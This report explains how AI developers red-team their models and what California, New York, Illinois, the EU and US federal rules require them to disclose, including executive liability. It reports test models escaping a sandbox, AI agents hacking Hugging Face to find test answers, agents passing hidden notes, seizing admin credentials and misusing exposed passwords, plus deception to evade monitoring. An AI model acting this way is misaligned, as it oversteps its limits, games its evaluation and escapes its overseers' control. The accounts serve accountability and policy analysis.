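# Mandatory disclosure of known AI flaws and the personal liability of executives

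## What is a known flaw in an AI system, and who knows about it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence attack their own systems before release to find out how they fail. Engineers call this adversarial testing, or red teaming. It leaves the company with a written record of ways its product fails, often before any customer uses it. A *known flaw* is a way of failing that someone in the company has found and recorded, whether or not anyone has told the company's leaders or users.

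Mandatory disclosure of a known flaw is a legal duty to report it to the public, a regulator or the people affected. Personal liability means that an individual, such as a chief executive, is legally responsible, and not only the company. California and the European Union already require the largest developers to publish some information about their tests. The rules on when a manager is liable for a dangerous product are much older than AI. The new laws mostly apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

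### How adversarial testing works

Red teaming comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there through Cold War simulations and computer security to AI, where few people had heard of it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

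A developer starts a test by choosing a harm to look for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes how the company looks for bad responses in long conversations, including ones about suicide. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second AI model plays that user over many turns. Anthropic then grades each conversation against a rubric, and it passes only if the model behaved appropriately throughout.

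Other tests rely on experts' judgement to rate severity. Anthropic had specialists work through attack scenarios to learn whether the same model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They mostly used an earlier version with its safeguards removed. They scored the help they got from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks, to 4, for the insight of a world-leading expert. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

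Next the company decides what to fix. Majumdar and colleagues want developers to track findings, rank them by risk, mitigate them and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They also accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. A developer can retrain the model, add a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or, much more quickly, rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

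The release decision comes last. Developers explain how they make it in a safety framework, their published rules for testing models and deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and commits not to deploy a model while that risk exceeds acceptable levels. When it does deploy a model, it records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. No part of this process follows a formula, and OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment".

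### Why the results are rates

A bug in ordinary software usually comes from one isolated mistake, such as a failure to check what a user types in, and a small change to the code removes it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many weaknesses of AI models have no such known fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny alterations to a picture can fool an image classifier, but they have made little progress against the problem. The paper recommends recording such a weakness as a class and each working attack as an instance of it, since a developer can block one attack without removing the weakness. Testers can therefore rarely say that a flaw is simply present or gone, so they report how often it appeared under stated conditions.

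How often an AI system shows a flaw can depend heavily on the conditions in which it runs. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately 60% of the time, give or take 14 points, when tested without a system prompt through the interface that outside programmers use. The same model responded appropriately 94% of the time, give or take 7 points, on claude.ai, the consumer site, where the system prompt adds safety instructions. The responses that fell short did not necessarily encourage self-harm. The weakness Anthropic singled out was a tendency to agree that self-harm can relieve painful emotions, in replies that otherwise discouraged it and pointed the user to human help. Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before launch, reported that this partly mitigated the weakness, and released the model.

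Whether a flaw counts as known can depend on whether anyone has written a test that would measure it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version avoided forbidden content in 27% of cases and the October version in 93%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were handling badly, and cautioned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Because it built the test after the August launch, it did not have the 27% figure at launch, though it already knew that it needed better measures of how the model treated people in distress.

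Figures from different dates are also hard to compare. In December 2025, Anthropic reported appropriate responses in 86% of long self-harm scenarios for its model Claude Opus 4.5. The figure in the 2026 card for the newer Mythos 5 is 54%, without a system prompt. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so the drop does not show that the newer model is worse. Rates among real users are even harder to determine, because dangerous conversations are so rare that, OpenAI warns, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported number.

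### Flaws, accepted risks, vulnerabilities and incidents

A flaw found in testing is a tendency of the system to do something it should not under some conditions. Whatever remains of that tendency after the company applies its safeguards is a *residual risk*, which the company accepts by releasing the model. Anthropic openly accepted such a risk in June 2026 when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disclosed in their card that the models handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem.

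A *security vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use to break into a system or misuse it. Computer security has established customs for reporting vulnerabilities, but many AI flaws involve no attacker. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites invented facts and racial bias in medical imaging as examples, and adds that flaws often come to light only when millions of people are using a model. Sometimes a test reveals both a vulnerability and a flaw. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser restrictions, a partner saw the model exploit a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Engineers can fix that vulnerability by closing the hole, but this does not remove the flaw, which is the model's tendency to use such holes.

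An *incident* is something that has happened. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines one type, the control incident, in which an AI agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. An AI agent is a system that acts by itself towards a goal. The guidance covers training and evaluation, so an incident can happen before a system is released. Frontier AI laws use a narrower term, *critical safety incident*, for events that developers must report.

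How a problem is classified can determine whether anyone outside the company learns of it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### How a finding travels up the company

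The person who knows most about a flaw is usually the tester who found it. The tester reports to a safety lead, who summarizes many findings for whichever group decides on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is unusually explicit about the steps above the safety lead. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

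That route is changing. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the rules was on the way. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

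A finding can seem less serious by the time it reaches executives, even if no one lies, partly because averages hide the worst results. Fable 5.1, tested without a system prompt, gave harmless answers to about 95% of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas. An executive who saw only that number would not know that the figure was 60% in long conversations about suicide.

The finding may also fall outside the remit of the body that decides whether to accept a risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control over a model. OpenAI counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as a severe harm. Self-harm by individual users is not one of the four categories. The GPT-5 addendum shows that OpenAI tests for it, but a bad result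 does not obviously trigger the framework's procedure for accepting or refusing a risk.

Developers also work under time and competitive pressure. In 2025 the news site The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI had also reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not rise. Even when an accurate warning reaches a company's leaders, they may overrule it. A board committee can question that decision only if management shows it the warning.

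People outside the company also know about flaws. Contractors and partner laboratories run some of the tests, and users come across flaws by chance. Their reports fare no better. Stanford HAI describes outsiders emailing the developer about a flaw, after which nobody hears of it again, or denouncing it on social media.

### Who hears of the flaw, and who answers for it

The public, regulators and courts learn different things from disclosure. The public gets documents such as system cards, which give rates but seldom name the people who made the decisions. A regulator can receive details in confidence that would be dangerous to publish. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024), an early opinion article, argues that publishing red-team results makes developers accountable but may also give attackers a blueprint. It proposes sending the results to a central body, together with logs of what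 the company did about them. A court can see internal emails, memos and minutes that the public and regulators seldom see, because a party to a lawsuit can compel the company to produce them. These documents can show who knew of a given rate and when.

Either a company or a person can be liable, and the case can be civil or criminal. If the company is liable, it pays, and its shareholders or insurers bear the cost. A person who is liable may owe money, lose the right to run a company or, in a criminal case, go to prison. In a civil case, an injured person or a public authority usually has to show that their account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

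In a hypothetical case, a company tests a chatbot before launch by running 100 long conversations with simulated users in distress. The chatbot encourages self-harm in 3 of them. The chief executive receives a memo with this result and approves the launch.

The 3% is a rough estimate. With a sample of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to about 8%, and if the testers picked hard cases, the rate among real users is probably lower. But a chatbot can have many users, and if the 3% rate held, a million such conversations would include 30,000 in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm.

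The chief executive's liability depends partly on *mental state*, meaning what a person intended, knew or ought to have known. The usual definitions in criminal law come from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on. A person acts with *intent* if they aim to cause the harm, and with *knowledge* if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. *Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Negligence* does not require awareness of the risk, but the risk must be serious and one the person should have noticed. In civil cases, failing to take reasonable care is generally enough for negligence. Under *strict liability*, mental state does not matter.

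The chief executive in the example does not want anyone hurt, which rules out intent. The memo proves knowledge of the flaw. With enough users, the chatbot is also practically certain to encourage someone to self-harm, but it is much less certain that anyone will be injured as a result. Recklessness fits best, and the dispute would then be over whether the risk was justified. That would depend on the consequences of a month's delay, whether a better system prompt would have made such responses less frequent, and how many people in distress the chatbot helps.

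If the safety lead had softened the memo to "in line with earlier models", or if the memo had gone no further than the release committee, the chatbot, its users and what the testers knew would all be the same. But the case against the chief executive would be for negligence at most, rather than recklessness.

Would a duty to disclose have revealed this flaw to the chatbot's users, or to anyone able to stop the launch? And would the company or the person who read the memo have had to answer for it?

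## What must AI developers disclose about their tests today?

The chatbot in the example encouraged self-harm in 3 of 100 test conversations. No American frontier AI law would require its developer to publish that figure or send it to a regulator. European Union officials could ask for the figure if the chatbot ran on a general-purpose model, but the chatbot's users still would not see it.

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government dropped an earlier reporting duty in January 2025 and has since asked for voluntary cooperation.

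### Frameworks, summaries, incident reports and raw results

A duty to publish a safety framework would require the chatbot's developer to explain how it looks for dangerous behaviour and how it decides whether to release a model. Readers would not learn how any particular model did under those rules.

A duty to summarise risk assessments comes closer to requiring disclosure of test results, but the company writes the summary and largely chooses how much detail to give. It could provide a page that includes the 3% figure, or just write "We tested conversations about self-harm and judged the remaining risk acceptable."

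Incident reporting starts only when something has gone wrong, and what a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident. If the definition requires an injury, a company can withhold a bad test result as long as nobody gets hurt.

Raw results would include the 100 transcripts, the rubric and the grades. An outsider could use these to check whether the testers had picked hard cases or graded leniently. Governments that want raw results ask to receive them confidentially, because transcripts of successful attacks could help attackers.

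### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. Legislators let companies choose their own thresholds, so a developer can set lenient ones and still comply with the law.

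The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card.

The phrase "catastrophic risk" sets an important limit on what developers must disclose. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder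 or theft without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in 30,000 separate conversations falls outside the definition, because the injuries do not come from one incident.

Because of this limit, only part of what a system card contains is mandatory. SB 53 requires Anthropic to summarise its tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, but Anthropic could lawfully have left out the 60% figure for long conversations about suicide. SB 243, a separate Californian law on companion chatbots, requires operators to publish their protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report how often they referred users to crisis services. It does not require test results either.

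A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and no official has to approve the redactions. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A separate duty covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

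Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as death or injury caused by theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or by loss of control of the model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". They therefore don't have to report deception that a red team set out to produce.

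The definition helps explain why California officials thought the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. A cyberattack by unsupervised agents is a listed event, but the resulting harm is reportable only if it comes from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The Act does not require any executive to sign anything, and it sets no penalty for individuals.

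SB 53 narrowly addresses the gap between the tester and the executive. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel through which employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report breaches of the Act or serious dangers from catastrophic risks. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. An executive who receives a report can hardly claim not to have known of the danger. The reports do not go to the public, but the employee may also go to the Attorney General.

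The case for such a light law is that nobody yet knows enough to write a stricter one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that premature rules might entrench bad policy, while late ones might leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence by relying on companies to manage their risks and disclose how, while public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments depend on the disclosures containing real evidence, and according to Ziosi, California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be.

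### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois used California's template, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

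The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so delaying a formal finding does not extend the deadline. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

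Large developers must also file a statement with that office every two years, naming their main owners and three contacts. The contacts answer the office's questions but do not vouch for the company's tests. The office's power to make rules may be more important, because it lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps ask for more detailed test results without a new statute, but only within the Act's purposes.

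Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also counts the audit among the law's few real departures from the common template. From January 2027, developers must report incidents, again within 72 hours, and issue transparency reports. The framework and audit requirements take effect in January 2028.

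The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets auditors see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make them read this material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also get a redacted copy.

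The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework. If the framework allows release at a given level of risk and the company releases at that level, the auditor has no deviation to report. The auditor may well have read about the flaw but does not have to mention it.

The audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. Latham & Watkins' client guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that auditors will look for clear lines of accountability and suggests that companies appoint a chief AI safety officer or someone in a similar role. But the lead auditor is the one who must sign the report. A false or missing disclosure can cost the company up to $1 million the first time and up to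 $3 million after that. Injured people cannot sue under either state's Act.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives regulators much more information than the state laws do. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, with exceptions for some open-source models. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations.

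The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to conduct and document adversarial testing. The American state laws have no direct equivalent, since they require a company to describe how it assesses risk and then to follow that description.

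A code of practice published by the Commission in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, or slightly later in some cases. The report explains why the company considers the systemic risks acceptable and includes the evaluation results, along with material to help officials interpret them, such as at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples are closer to raw results than anything the state laws require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta declined but must still comply with the Act by other means.

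The public gets far less information than officials, who receive the full frameworks and model reports but must keep them confidential. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material.

It is less clear whether the chatbot's 3% would appear in a model report. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A company could decide that encouragement of self-harm is or is not one of them. The AI Office can request documents in either case, but it would need a reason to do so.

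The EU also has a lower threshold for incident reporting. Under the AI Act, one person's death is a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The code gives companies 10 days to report a death, two to five days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days to report most other serious harm. A user's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California, though the company would first have to suspect a link.

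Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that means up to $300 million. The provider pays the fine, and no executive has to sign the model report under threat of personal punishment.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security vulnerabilities in software and hardware, and its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, before most of the Act. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. These go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which none of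 the frontier AI laws requires. The Act probably covers chatbot apps that people install, but it may not cover services that run only in a browser.

Developers must report a vulnerability only once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. If a developer's own red team finds it before anyone exploits it, the developer has no duty to report it. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, so they will have to fix any they find before release, but they will not have to tell anyone about them.

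| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Reporting from September 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500m revenue | Same as California | Same as California | General-purpose models; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Makers of software and hardware sold in the EU |
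| **Test results** | Summary, catastrophic risks only | Same as California | Same as California, plus redacted compliance audit | Documentation on request; under the code, detailed report with samples | None |
| **Recipient** | Public; state emergency office for internal use and incidents | Public; financial services department for internal use and incidents | Public; state emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | National response team, ENISA and affected users |
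| **When results are due** | At release; internal use quarterly | Same as California | Same as California; audit published within 30 days | On request; under the code, normally by release | No duty |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 24 hours for a first warning |
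| **Redactions** | Trade secrets, security, public safety, legal compliance | Same as California | Same as California | Public versions only | Authorities may delay sharing a report |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | 2.5% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| **Must an executive sign?** | No | No | No, only the lead auditor | No | No |
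| **Penalty aimed at executives?** | No | No | No | No | None at EU level |

### What happens to a flaw the company has accepted

These laws are hard to apply to self-harm, because legislators wrote most of them with larger disasters in mind. Suppose instead that a model gives testers expert-level help with a biological weapon in 3 of 100 attempts. The company adds a filter, judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model.

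In California the company would have to include this assessment and its result in the transparency report. It could write that the model "showed some relevant capability, which safeguards reduce to an acceptable level", and leave out the 3% or redact it for public safety. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. That ban would probably cover a claim that the tests had found nothing, but it is much less clear that it would cover a vague sentence that is true.

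The framework would describe the level of risk the company accepts in general. The company would not file an incident report, since nothing has happened yet. An Illinois auditor would object only if the release broke the company's own rules, and the Cyber Resilience Act would not apply without an attacker. The AI Office would be best placed to learn about the flaw if the company had signed the code, because it would receive the evaluation, some of the model's answers and the company's reasons for going ahead with the release.

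The public is most likely to learn of the flaw from California's summary, and a regulator from the EU's model report. Neither law makes the company publish the name of the person who accepted the risk.

### The federal government

For a little over a year, the federal government asked for red-team results. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to supply the results of relevant red-team tests and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until the government standards agency NIST issued guidance on testing, the requirement covered tests for a list of dangers that included help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but not self-harm.

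The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. An individual who wilfully refuses to supply information that the government requires under that Act can be committing a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. On paper, an executive who deliberately withheld the results therefore faced a kind of personal risk that none of the newer AI laws creates. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

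Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has invited developers to let the government test covered models for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Under the order, this is voluntary, but a pending Senate bill would make access compulsory. Access to a model does not necessarily include access to the company's records, so government testers might find a flaw without learning that the company already knew about it.

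On 29 September 2026 the White House unveiled another order and an accord with the industry, Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump also told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The same day, he promised that the government would not limit the technology's development.

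The one-page accord has more to do with testing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies are to adopt and monitor internal controls, and hire an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee is to receive reports from the auditors and, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026), from the teams that operate the controls.

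That last step could matter a good deal if companies take it seriously, because a warning about a flaw could reach the board even if the chief executive did not pass it on. But the reports would go to the company's own directors, and press accounts of the four steps mention no duty to publish the reports or send them to a regulator.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about 10 people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Neither would have any obvious power to punish a company that broke its promises. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, told them that the risks would fall only with robust legal liability, regulation and an end to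 the race between developers. The accord leaves room for turning its steps into law "over time".

The accord is the only document here that executives signed themselves, and nobody can enforce it, though state law may give it some force indirectly. If a developer publicly claimed to have the accord's controls against catastrophic risk and did not have them, California's Attorney General could argue that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages that risk. The company would be liable for the penalty of up to $1 million. The accord does not appear to exempt companies from the Illinois audit. A company can follow a federal document instead of the state's Act only if that document requires an equivalent audit, and the accord only requests one.

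## Have the disclosures made so far revealed the flaws?

AI companies have revealed serious flaws in their systems, but rarely because a law required it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The public learned of this first from Hugging Face, then from OpenAI's announcements, journalists and a state lawsuit. Nobody has identified a mandatory incident report that helped bring it to light. California keeps the reports it receives under SB 53 confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due before 2027, so officials may know of cases that the public does not.

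### Scores for transparency

In 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well 16 companies had kept them. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company reported the adversarial testing it had used to decide that a model was fit to deploy. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

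A company that missed a point did not necessarily break a promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%, and they may have good reasons not to disclose how they do that. A company can also earn a point without being candid, because each criterion is marked yes or no, and a company that barely meets it gets the same credit as one that publishes every failure rate.

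In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with a range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practice any of the 12 already had on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power does not fully explain the low scores.

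The detailed scores matter more here than the totals. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether they have kept a commitment. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and a reader of most of these frameworks could not tell who would have the final say on accepting a known flaw. The study graded only what companies published, though, and some may have had clearer arrangements internally.

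The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic scorecard, covers more subjects, including training data and how people use the models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. They changed some of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

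All this grading relies on public documents, which cannot show what a company found and left out. Identifying those omissions requires comparing what the company said at the time with internal records that come out later. The Hugging Face breach allows such a comparison.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and confined them to a sandbox. They could still install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. The models, running as agents, exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers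 and downloaded four private code repositories.

The technical report also records what happened inside OpenAI in the two months before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents begin leaving each other notes in Artifactory, then use a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. | Nothing |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator credentials for Artifactory. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | Nothing |
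| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashes Artifactory. Responders discover the compromise, take the system offline and add restrictions. Cyber tests resume on 7 July. | Nothing |
| 8–13 July | Agents find another way out and break into Hugging Face. | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI has not yet connected the attack to its tests. | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, traces it and contacts Hugging Face. | OpenAI discloses its role on 21 July. |
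| Late August | OpenAI completes its technical report. | The report reveals the earlier warnings. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face could not yet say whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The announcement explained how the models got out and what they were looking for. It did not mention the notes in May, the alert in June or the compromise that had forced OpenAI to take Artifactory offline two weeks earlier.

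OpenAI labeled its findings preliminary and promised a fuller report, which it published about five weeks later. Investigators also need time to connect old alerts to a new attack. But anyone who read only the July announcement would have thought the models had surprised the company. By the time of the August report, Axios' headline was *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

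According to the technical report, an internal team had seen agents using the message board in May. In June, responders traced an alert to agents who were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. Yet when Artifactory crashed in July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The company had held written evidence of the flaw for weeks, but the people who could have stopped the tests apparently did not have all the relevant information.

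OpenAI and the state of California disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. In its report, OpenAI says that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If OpenAI's dates are right, its monitoring did detect the activity, but six days after the attack had ended.

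### How the other incidents came out

On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face breach, but it reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed passwords or similar credentials to get into accounts on other services. Four of these accounts were connected to the Hugging Face attack.

Other incidents came out through outside pressure. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those cases may have been minor, so the July statement could still be accurate, but readers could not have inferred from it that there were so many.

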